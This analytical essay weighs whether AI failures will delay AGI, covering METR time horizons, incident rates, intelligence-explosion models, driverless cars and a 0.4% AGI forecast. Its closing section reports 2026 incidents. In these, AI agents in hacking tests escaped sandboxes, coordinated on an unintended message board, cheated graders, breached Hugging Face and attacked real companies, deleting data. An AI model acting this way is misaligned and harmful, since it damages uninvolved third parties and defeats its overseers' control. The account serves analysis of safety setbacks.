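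An eight-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people eight hours; models are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, so a model may always complete some and always fail others. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running GPT-5 again would help with the tasks that had mixed results, but not with those it always failed.

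### The trend, and what it leaves out

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes half the time. On software tasks, this horizon doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). In January 2026 the longest horizon was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. METR then estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. By March, Cotra, who now works at METR, thought the January forecast was much too conservative.

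The 80% horizon is shorter, but it has also grown. When the Forecasting Research Institute began surveying its expert panel on 20 April 2026, the longest on record was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, at 3.1 hours. The panel's median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The 18-day gap depends on when METR published its results, so it doesn't measure how fast AI improved. In early September, the Mythos preview was still the latest model on METR's page.

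METR had trouble keeping up because it was running out of hard tasks, a shortage it acknowledged in January even as it enlarged its set (METR, 2026). The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR now labels any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. In November it published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. That update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that these abilities are also becoming harder to measure.

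The speed of the trend seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which might also change the doubling time.

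Each doubling also may not be an equal step in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people two minutes are almost as hard for models as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, so some of the early growth in the chart required little improvement in ability.

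The measure's biggest limitation is its choice of tasks. The tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity problems with clear instructions, and a program can check most of the answers. The people METR times are new to each problem, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours of work for a new contractor than for someone who knows the project. METR found that models do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests score it. It expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. METR doesn't report a horizon for 99% reliability, which is closer to what a hospital or a bank would want, because measuring one would take many more tasks.

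The November update included some tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The case for mere delay is therefore strong for work that a program can check, where developers can train a model on its own successes and failures. It is weaker for work that nobody can judge quickly.

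### Why incidents can rise while errors fall

If models are improving, it may seem odd that reports of AI incidents keep increasing. But the number of incidents on record depends on three quantities:

recorded incidents = uses × incidents per use × share reported

Suppose use triples and the number of incidents per use halves. If people report the same share of incidents as before, the number of reports grows by half even though the product is twice as safe. Something similar has happened to Waymo, the driverless taxi company. Enrico (2026) reports in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, but the rate per mile fell and most of the crashes were minor.

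Failure rates are harder to calculate for most AI products than for cars, because cars have odometers, while nobody outside the company knows how much people use the AI product. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, logged 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than in 2023. Over roughly the same period, ChatGPT went from about 100 million weekly users to about 300 million. Dividing incidents by users suggests that the rate halved, but the database also covers deepfakes, facial recognition and cars, and a weekly user might ask one question or a thousand. Journalists' interest in AI failures may also have changed, which would affect how many were reported. The figures show only that a rising count is compatible with a falling rate.

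Charlotin's list of invented court citations has the same gap, because nobody counts how many filings lawyers prepare with AI. For the break-ins during security tests in 2026, the right denominator would be the number of runs in which a model had a comparable chance to escape. A comparable chance is hard to define, since a model with more tools and time has more chances. The error rate also depends on the unit used. A newer model might make fewer errors per step but more per task, because people give it longer tasks.

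A falling accident rate is good evidence that engineers are making progress on a problem. The public may not be calmer, though, because people experience the total number of accidents, and some accidents are much worse than others.

### Could AI remove the remaining obstacles itself?

Human researchers have made most of the progress so far. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) ask what would happen if AI took over the research. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent scientists warning about AI's dangers, as well as researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic.

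AI systems that are good at AI research add to the effective number of researchers, who build better AI systems, which add still more researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that there could be the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level systems need about as much computing power to run as today's. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10¹³ tokens (short pieces of text) a day, and a model uses about 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person a working day. That many researchers might soon overcome an obstacle that a few thousand people have not.

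Parts of the loop already exist. Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. It also reports that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. Chan and colleagues also cite a more tentative extrapolation that if METR's horizons kept doubling about every three months, as they have since 2024, AI would be able to complete research projects lasting several months by mid-2028.

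Whether the loop speeds up or fades depends on how fast new ideas get harder to find. Chan and colleagues model this under full automation, with *A* standing for the quality of AI software:

dA/dt = c × A^(1 + λ − β)

The constant *c* sets the starting pace, λ measures how strongly progress responds to extra research labour, and β measures how quickly the remaining ideas get harder. If λ is larger than β, progress accelerates. Estimates from three areas of AI research average 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. With these values, each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the first nine take about 17 months in total, and progress is then more than ten times as fast as at the start.

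The result is fragile, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. In two of the three research areas, the 90% interval for λ/β includes values below 1, which would mean that progress slows down. The historical data also come from years when computing power was growing rapidly, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from more hardware. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited evidence suggests that software alone couldn't produce an explosion.

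Time is another constraint. In the calculation above, the third doubling takes only about 2.6 months, but a leading model's training run can last three months or more. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that if each trip around the loop takes a fixed time, capabilities can still grow very fast, but they can't approach infinity at a particular date, as they do in the equation. That would require the time per trip to shrink rapidly towards zero. Developers can shorten it somewhat by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, but nobody knows how much time this will save.

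The claim that failures only delay AGI could hold even without an intelligence explosion. If AI only doubled the pace of research, problems that would have taken 20 years might take ten. But the claim holds only if more research of this kind can overcome the remaining obstacles.

### OpenAI's research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) gives some idea of how far AI is already helping to develop AI. Researchers at the company hand tasks to AI agents. In October the agents completed without help 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that the 46% refers to delegated tasks, so it is not a share of all the company's research.

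Success rates varied widely around that average. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed on 75% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that serves a finished model to users (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*). Fortune (2026) reported in September that people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful jobs that took agents four to eight hours.

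A simple formula shows why the difficult tasks matter so much. Suppose agents do a fraction *f* of a project's work instantly, and people need as long as before for the rest. The project then goes faster by a factor of:

1 / (1 − f)

The factor is about 1.9 at 46%, 4.8 at 79% and 1.3 at 25%. Real gains are probably smaller, because researchers presumably delegate the tasks that suit agents best and then check the results. The formula also implies that automation looks unimpressive until late, since going from 46% to 90% would raise the factor from 1.9 to 10.

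METR has estimated that AI may have doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, and a direct experiment found a gain of similar size from switching to a newer model. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This was a pilot with one well-defined task, so the gain on messier research could be quite different.

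Sceptics can point out that AI systems do much worse at real work than charts of AI progress suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared OpenAI's and Google's internal data with time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

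These results are a good reason to distrust forecasts that take a date directly from METR's chart, but a weaker reason to expect progress to stop. The success rate of OpenAI's models on the company's own research tasks, which are much closer to real work than a benchmark is, doubled in seven months. If the success rate on inference code were still 25% after several more generations of models, that persistent error ought to count against the engineering view.

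### Nobody can describe the route

Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026), in *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, object that Chan and colleagues never specify how automated research would lead to superhuman AI. They argue that nobody could, because nobody knows how to build AGI. Progress could stall on hardware, data, model design, or something researchers haven't thought of. It might even depend on a new breakthrough in cognitive science. AI companies are in effect hoping that their systems will work out how to build AGI, and Hattiangadi and colleagues don't think the ability to write and debug code is evidence that the systems will.

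They somewhat overstate their opponents' position by writing that Chan and colleagues predict full automation of AI research by 2028. Chan and colleagues only call full automation within a few years a possibility to take seriously. But the objection doesn't depend on the date. Automated research works best where an agent can make a change, run a test and see whether a number went up. If AGI needs a new concept, there may be no number to track until someone has thought of that concept. METR's finding that models could not design a single useful evaluation fits this worry fairly well.

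Engineers often make progress without a complete plan. In 2019 nobody could have said precisely how to build a system that solves research-level mathematics, but that turned out to be poor evidence that it wouldn't happen. Hattiangadi and colleagues conclude that the expectation of AGI soon is "baseless", but not knowing how to build it is a reason for uncertainty, not for confidence that no way exists. They ask why machines should be able to build something more intelligent than people if people can't. One answer is that people already build machines that are better than their designers at particular things, such as chess, and AI research might turn out to be another.

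The two sides disagree mainly about whether the remaining obstacles are many ordinary problems or include at least one that needs a new idea. Shrinking errors support the first view for the obstacles where they have occurred, but they can't rule out a conceptual problem that current tests don't measure.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are a good precedent for people who think today's failures will delay AGI rather than rule it out. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her, as an unknown object, a vehicle and a bicycle, and discarded her earlier positions each time, so it couldn't predict her path. Its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk.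 Uber had also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while the software was driving, and the safety driver was looking at a phone.

Uber stopped testing on public roads for about nine months. In December 2020, it handed its driverless-car division over to Aurora, a competitor.

Cruise, which belonged to General Motors, got further before its accident. In October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then misclassified the crash as a side collision and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of misrepresenting the accident. Cruise took its cars off the road nationwide, and its chief executive resigned. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10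 billion on Cruise.

The accidents were only part of the reason these businesses ended. Both were losing a lot of money, and General Motors cited the cost of expanding and growing competition. Cruise also made things worse by not telling regulators everything. But the accidents lost both companies time and trust that they could not easily spare.

Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, kept going and opened a service without safety drivers to the public near Phoenix in October 2020. By September 2026 it was operating in 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In October it announced nearly 250 square miles of extra coverage in five areas, including Los Angeles and Nashville (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). California's regulator recorded 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in September,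 though the cars drove nearly half their miles without a passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

Waymo's safety record is good. The company's own researchers studied 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025 and found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than they would expect from human drivers in the same places. Waymo now drives about 50 million miles a quarter, and El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that its advantage has held as it has grown. Deaths are harder to compare because they are rare. American drivers have a little more than one fatal accident per 100 million miles, so at its current pace Waymo needs about six months to drive the distance in which human drivers would be expected to have one.

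Waymo's cars still run into situations they have no script for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). Marcus said such unusual cases would keep causing failures, and he was right that they wouldn't run out. But Waymo could run a useful service without eliminating them, as long as it made them rare and made sure that a confused car usually stopped instead of hitting someone.

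More than eight years passed between Herzberg's death and Waymo's service in 14 cities. It's hard to say how much of that time was due to the accidents, because the technical problem was also harder than the industry had expected. In 2017, for example, General Motors planned to launch a robotaxi service in big cities in 2019.

The history of driverless cars has serious weaknesses as a guide to AGI. Driving is one task, and Waymo could begin with a few sunny suburbs, map them in detail and add new places when it was ready. A company can likewise release an AI system for a few jobs at a time, but the system isn't AGI until it can do nearly all jobs, including ones nobody prepared it for. General intelligence also has no agreed measure of success like the injuries per mile used for driverless cars.

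Some technologies also don't survive their accidents, so an example of one that did can mislead. Passenger airships did not recover from the *Hindenburg* fire in 1937, though aeroplanes were already overtaking them. A driverless car that fails can hurt the people near it, but other companies' cars can keep operating. A highly capable AI system could do damage in thousands of places at once, and governments might respond by restricting the whole industry instead of one company.

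## The case that AGI is possible but may be stopped by cost, law or events

Someone can expect AI to keep improving, and even think AGI is likely in the long run, but still doubt that it will arrive by any date people now discuss. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argued for this position in detail in 2023. Neither was hostile to the technology. Sanders worked at OpenAI, and Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK. They estimated a 0.4% chance by 2043 of what they call "transformative AGI", which has to meet the essay contest's demanding standard on cost and wide use.

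They listed ten conditions that the world would have to meet by 2043, estimated the chance of each, and multiplied.

### The ten estimates

The chance that two things both happen is the chance of the first, multiplied by the chance of the second if the first has happened:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

The last term is a conditional probability, and it can differ a lot from the ordinary probability of B. For example, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that a world on its way to AGI would build chip factories much faster than today's world. They also thought a major war would be more likely in that world, because countries falling behind might attack. With ten conditions, the estimate for each one should assume that all the earlier conditions have been met.

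The table sorts their estimates into four groups. The last column gives the total if everything in that group were certain and the other estimates stayed the same.

| Group | Estimates | Chance for the whole group | Total if the group were certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software and robots | Algorithms for AGI 60%; AI that learns faster than people 40%; cheap, capable robots 60% | 14.4% | 2.8% |
| Cost and production | Running cost below $25 an hour 16%; enough chips and power 46% | 7.4% | 5.4% |
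| Regulation and AI-caused delay | No derailment by regulation 70%; none by AI-caused delay 90% | 63% | 0.63% |
| Other shocks | No derailment by war 70%; none by pandemic 90%; none by depression 95% | 60% | 0.67% |

The total is 0.144 × 0.074 × 0.63 × 0.60, or about 0.4%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders based their 60% for algorithms largely on a list of failures. The OpenWorm project had spent a decade trying to simulate a worm with only 302 neurons, and its simulated worms still could not crawl or eat. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten, but by 2022 there was a worldwide shortage of radiologists. A charity shut down its chatbot for people with eating disorders within days of launch because it gave advice that could make anorexia worse. The charity said it had not seen such advice in thousands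 of test conversations. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concluded that AI still lacked something fundamental, although they couldn't say what.

Some of this evidence is about obstacles to using AI, not about algorithms. The paper quotes a developer of radiology software who complains that hospitals lock up their data and doubts that even a perfect algorithm could get through the American regulatory system. A separate estimate already covers regulation, so counting these obstacles against the algorithms as well makes the total too low.

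The 40% for fast learning is based on how long practice takes. An AI chef can't bake a hundred soufflés in a row, improving the recipe each time, any faster than a person can. People need 20 or 30 years to learn a complex job, so AI that arrived shortly before 2043 and learned at the same pace might not be doing such jobs until the 2070s. Developers could get around this with realistic simulations, recordings of people at work, or thousands of copies that practise at once and share what they learn.

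The obvious objection is that people learn to drive in tens of hours, not decades, and that thousands of copies of an AI system should learn much faster than one. Sanders replied that copies help less when each attempt is expensive or needs human supervision, as in learning to teach children to swim. That is a fair point, but it applies much less to programming and AI research, where an AI system can get feedback in minutes.

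The difficulty with robots is more the number needed than the price. A body that lasted 20,000 hours could cost $200,000 and add only $10 an hour to the price of labour. But robots working 800 billion hours a year would wear out 40 million bodies a year. Anyone who thinks AGI doesn't need robots can set this estimate to 100%, which raises the total to 0.67%.

### Where the 16% comes from

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders start their estimate of the running cost with the human brain, which they think performs between 10²⁰ and 10²¹ operations a second. Some other researchers give far lower figures, down to 10¹⁵. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders defend their estimate by pointing out that a real neuron is much more complicated than a unit in an artificial network. In one experiment, researchers needed about 1,000 artificial units to imitate a single neuron.

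Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip in 2023, managed about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, and they assumed it would cost $2.50 an hour to use on a large scale. At the lower figure for the brain, an AGI would therefore cost:

10²⁰ / 10¹⁵ × $2.50 = $250,000 an hour

At the higher figure, it would cost $2.5 million an hour. The cost has to fall by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000 to reach $25 an hour, and they expected better hardware to reduce it by a factor of only 10 to 100 by 2043. Electricity alone could cost $100,000 an hour for the larger system, and they saw little prospect of transistors that use thousands of times less energy.

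The rest of the saving would have to come from AGI that needs much less computation than a brain. They had no good way to estimate this, so they spread their bets evenly over ten possibilities, from less than a hundred-thousandth of a brain to more than 100,000 brains, with 10% on each. If hardware became ten times as cost-effective, which they gave a 50% chance, only the lowest of these possibilities would bring the cost below $25. A hundredfold improvement (40%) would let in the lowest two, a thousandfold improvement (6%) the lowest three, and a ten-thousandfold improvement (2%) the lowest four:

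0.50 × 10% + 0.40 × 20% + 0.06 × 30% + 0.02 × 40% = 15.6%

In each of these cases, the next possibility up comes to exactly $25 an hour, and their 16% seems to leave it out. Including it would raise the estimate to about 26% and the final total to 0.64%. Sanders has also said that he could fairly easily be persuaded to accept a somewhat lower figure for the brain, and that lowering it by a factor of 10 to 100 would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the running-cost estimate. That would give a total of 0.65% to 0.9%.

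These changes are modest. The bigger problem with starting from the brain is that AGI may need much less computation than a brain does. AI already matches people on many tests of image recognition using far less computation than these figures imply for the parts of the brain that handle vision. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders accept this possibility, and were 99% sure it would be the explanation if cheap AGI did arrive by 2043. Their most important number therefore depends on a quantity they admit they know almost nothing about. Spreading probability evenly over ten possibilities is a reasonable way to express that ignorance, but it is a poor basis for a confident forecast.

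The 46% estimate for chips and power has the same weakness. They thought that for AI to do a tenth of the world's work, the world might need fewer than 100,000 silicon wafers (the discs that manufacturers cut into chips) or more than a billion. They considered seven levels of need equally likely. The 46% is the average of the chances of meeting each level, which were 98% at the two lowest and under 1% at the two highest.

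### How much a safety setback matters

The estimates for regulation and AI-caused delay, the two closest to safety setbacks, together lower the overall chance of AGI by 37%. Those for cost and production lower it by 93%, and those for software and robots by 86%. If Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are right about the other estimates, removing every risk of a ban or a deliberate slowdown would only raise the chance of AGI by 2043 from 0.4% to 0.63%.

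They define AI-caused delay narrowly, as something like an expensive early AGI warning people that it would be dangerous to go further. An incident like the Hugging Face breach would mainly affect the 70% figure, which covers deliberate slowdowns by companies and society as well as by governments. Their precedents include nuclear power since the 1970s and human cloning since the 1990s. Developers may also ask for restraint. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for companies and countries to cooperate to "pace" the AI frontier, as Franzen reports in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026).

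Regulation has a small effect in this calculation partly because the chance it reduces is already tiny. A reader who is much more optimistic about the technology might give 90% to software and robots as a group, and 90% to cost and production. The total is then about 31%, and removing the risk of regulation and AI-caused delay raises it to 48%, an increase of about 18 percentage points, compared with 0.2 in the original. People who think AGI is close therefore have much more reason to care about law and safety setbacks than people who think it is decades away.

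The 70% could also be far too high. If every major country enforced a ban, the figure would fall close to zero, however good the algorithms were.

### Does multiplying ten estimates work?

A long enough list of conditions can make almost anything look unlikely. *The multiple stage fallacy*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, illustrates this with a forecast by the election forecaster Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination, because Trump had to get through six stages and Silver gave him a 50% chance at each. After Trump had passed the first four, this reasoning implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%, and he went on to win the nomination.

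Part of the trouble is that people are reluctant to give very high probabilities. Ten conditions at 90% each together have only a 35% chance of being met. To reach 50%, each would have to be about 93%, and a forecaster who says "93%" ten times sounds overconfident even when the numbers are right. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledged that any method like theirs is "almost fated to produce low odds". They argued that their estimates were properly conditional and that their conditions were general enough to cover many routes to AGI.

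Making estimates properly conditional is difficult, though. As Yudkowsky points out, people change their minds much less when they imagine a surprise than when one actually happens. The resulting error can be very large if the conditions share a cause. Suppose AI research is either easy or hard, with equal chances. If it is easy, each of ten conditions has a 90% chance of being met, and if it is hard, each has a 10% chance. Each condition then has a 50% chance overall. Someone who multiplied ten 50% chances would get 0.1%, but the true chance of meeting all ten is about 17%, nearly all of it from the case where research is easy. Assuming the first condition is met, a careful forecaster would give the second an 82% chance rather than 50%, because meeting the first makes it likely that research is easy.

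The ten estimates may contain several mistakes of this kind. Much of the 30% risk from war comes from a possible Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which in 2019 had 92% of the world's capacity to make the most advanced chips. But the estimate assumes an earlier condition has been met, that chip production has grown enormously, and Taiwan would probably matter less then. Sanders accepted this criticism and said the estimate may have relied too much on where factories are now.

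The list is also lopsided, because it includes events that could delay AGI, such as wars and depressions, but none that could speed it up, such as a government crash programme or an investment boom. On the authors' figures, AGI has about a 1.1% chance of being on course for 2043 before any disruption. If an unexpected push had even a 5% chance of bringing AGI by 2043 when it would otherwise have missed the date, the total would rise from 0.4% to about 5.3%. With a 1% chance, it would be about 1.4%. Five per cent may be generous, since a boom would not make up a 40-year delay. But the authors have agreed that including such events would give a much higher total.

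Breaking a forecast into steps isn't always a mistake. Yudkowsky had criticised Jeff Kaufman's step-by-step estimate of the chances that cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman replied that he wanted to see more examples of how the method performs before calling it a fallacy. Businesses regularly use it to estimate how many website visitors will buy something, and it works fairly well, but they can check each step against thousands of past visitors, while AGI forecasters have no past AGIs to check against. The 0.4% is therefore probably too low, and the list of conditions is more useful than the number because it lets people who disagree find the step they disagree about.

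### What has changed since 2023

Driving was one of the main examples used to argue that AI lacked something fundamental. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote that Waymo had worked on the problem for 14 years without matching human drivers, and they listed more than 20 predictions about self-driving cars that had turned out too optimistic. They also said they would not be surprised if self-driving cars succeeded commercially before 2030. Waymo has since succeeded, so a forecaster starting today couldn't use driving as evidence that AI fails at jobs far easier than AGI.

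Their evidence about language models dates from the time of GPT-4, before models could spend hours on a programming task or help to run AI research. They also expected AI to do little to speed up its own development, which Sanders said was probably their biggest disagreement with their critics. The success rates on OpenAI's research tasks don't settle that disagreement, but they make the critics' case look stronger than it did in 2023. Their hardware figures are also out of date. They assumed that Nvidia was starting from about 20,000 wafers' worth of AI chips a year, and investment has grown enormously since.

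An optimist might now raise the estimates for algorithms from 60% to 95% and for fast learning from 40% to 80%. These changes alone raise the total to only 1.3%. If the optimist also puts running cost and production at 80% each, the total becomes 11%. Cost therefore still matters more than anything else in this framework, and progress on software has not established how much computation an AGI will need to do a plumber's or a surgeon's job.

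### Missing 2043 is different from never arriving

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give AGI a 0.4% chance of arriving by 2043, but the remaining 99.6% includes the chance that it arrives later. They apply the same framework to 2100 and find transformative AGI "rather likely" by then. They also think that AI as intelligent as people, but too expensive for most jobs, might well exist by 2043. Such AI could count as AGI under the wording of OpenAI's charter.

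Most of their ten conditions are obstacles only because of the deadline. If AI needed 30 years of practice to learn a profession, AGI would still arrive, only later. A war that destroyed Taiwan's chip factories would set the industry back by years, until other countries had built new ones. To get the 30% risk from war, they multiply a 40% chance of a severe war by a 75% chance that such a war would delay AGI past the deadline, and they get the 5% risk from a depression in a similar way. None of these estimates measures the chance that AGI never happens.

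Cost could be a longer-lasting barrier. If an AGI needed as much computation as 100 brains, running it would still cost about $2,500 an hour on hardware 10,000 times as cost-effective as the H100. But brains show that general intelligence can run cheaply on some kind of hardware, so this barrier would come from the limits of computer chips and engineers' ideas, either of which could change over a century. A ban could also last, but only if governments kept enforcing it as the technology became cheaper and easier to copy.

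### Capable AI in slow institutions

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and consider it a transformative technology. But they think how quickly people and organisations change will limit AI's effects on society more than its abilities will. This builds on the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay in which Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without being a separate, superintelligent species.

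Kapoor and colleagues give medicine as an example. AI may well speed up the discovery of new drugs, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the need to protect patients. A hundred times as many promising drugs would not produce a hundred times as many treatments if they all had to go through the same slow trials. They think this process can change, and they want researchers to ask which trials could safely be faster and whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing.

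They also say that self-driving cars meet resistance despite being safer than human drivers. In the three years since Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote, driving has gone from an example of a technical barrier to one of a social barrier, at least where Waymo operates. Other failures on the 2023 list might change in the same way, which is a reason to check whether an AI product is absent because it doesn't work or because an institution hasn't accepted it.

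The two papers could describe the same future differently. If, in 2043, AI could do nearly every job cheaply but hospitals, courts and schools still used it for only a small part of their work, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders would say that transformative AGI had not arrived, because their definition requires wide use. Kapoor and colleagues would say that AI had the abilities but institutions were still adapting to it. Neither description would support the claim that AGI can't be built.

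Slow institutions are also less of an obstacle to building AGI than to using it. A hospital has to satisfy regulators, insurers and patients before it changes how it treats people, whereas an AI company can give its own research to AI agents as soon as they are good enough. If AI could automate that research, it might reach AGI inside a few companies long before most of the economy had adapted. Kapoor and colleagues take this possibility seriously but see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to check and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the test with newer models, and acceptable papers would be a sign that AI companies had escaped the bottleneck that still held back their customers.

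## What the 2026 incidents showed, and how long they delayed development

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had to guess how much a safety setback would slow AI development. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had several such setbacks, and OpenAI published enough about its own to measure the delay roughly. The models involved were in training or under test, mostly without the safeguards that come with the companies' products. None of the setbacks involved a system deployed to customers or the public.

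### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. In its test, ExploitGym, a model must exploit a flaw in software and bring back a hidden string of characters, the flag, as proof. To see the most the models could do, OpenAI reduced their tendency to refuse and left out the filters that block dangerous requests in its products. It intended each agent (a copy of a model working through a task on its own) to stay in a sandbox without direct internet access.

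According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents began leaving each other messages in May, during training, on an internal system that OpenAI had not meant as a message board. In July, during the ExploitGym test, they got onto the internet, and some searched other companies' computers for the test's answers. Between 10 and 12 July they broke into Hugging Face using exposed credentials and previously unknown software flaws. They ran programs on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

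A research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of this, though GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI didn't connect it to its own models until 20 July, and publicly disclosed the link the next day.

The agents gained nothing from the break-in. Most had already obtained the correct flag by cheating, but some had read online that the grader also checked whether a solver had used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so the days agents spent attacking Hugging Face did not improve their scores. The agents were also stuck on tasks that may have no solution. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

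One of the agents wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure without authorisation, then carried on after another agent posted "GO". Others read the board, described the activity as unethical and took no part.

In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) called the breach "an unprecedented cyber incident". In August it called it a "warning shot" and faulted both its training and its supervision. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a training run in which agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when their tools didn't work, and the training sometimes rewarded them for it. An internal team had noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant those findings were. OpenAI also had monitors that read models'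 written reasoning but wasn't running them on this test. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach.

### Anthropic's four cases

Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) nine days after OpenAI's announcement. In September it added a fourth incident, from January. All four happened in hacking exercises from the same outside supplier. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open, so these models could get online without breaking out of anything.

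In the case that worries Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public library that programmers install software from. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a real security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the exercise's fictional target, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records. An internal research model broke into the accounts of unrelated third parties but stopped once it concluded that they were real. In the January case, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task.

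In July, Anthropic thought these cases were closer to operational failures, in which models attacked real targets because they mistook them for part of a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had been reckless and had read the evidence in ways that let them continue. It had rerun Mythos 5 from points partway through the attack, adding stronger hints that the surroundings were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the same computer outputs without the earlier context, they were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic found no concealment, no cooperation between agents and no goals beyond the assigned task.

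Anthropic's search also makes it possible to calculate a rate, which most incident counts don't. The first three incidents comprised six runs out of roughly 141,000 in which Anthropic thought a model could have reached the internet, or about one in 23,500. The break-ins were rare mostly because the circumstances that led to them were rare, so the low rate doesn't show that the models usually held back in such situations. When Anthropic built a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted targets, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs.

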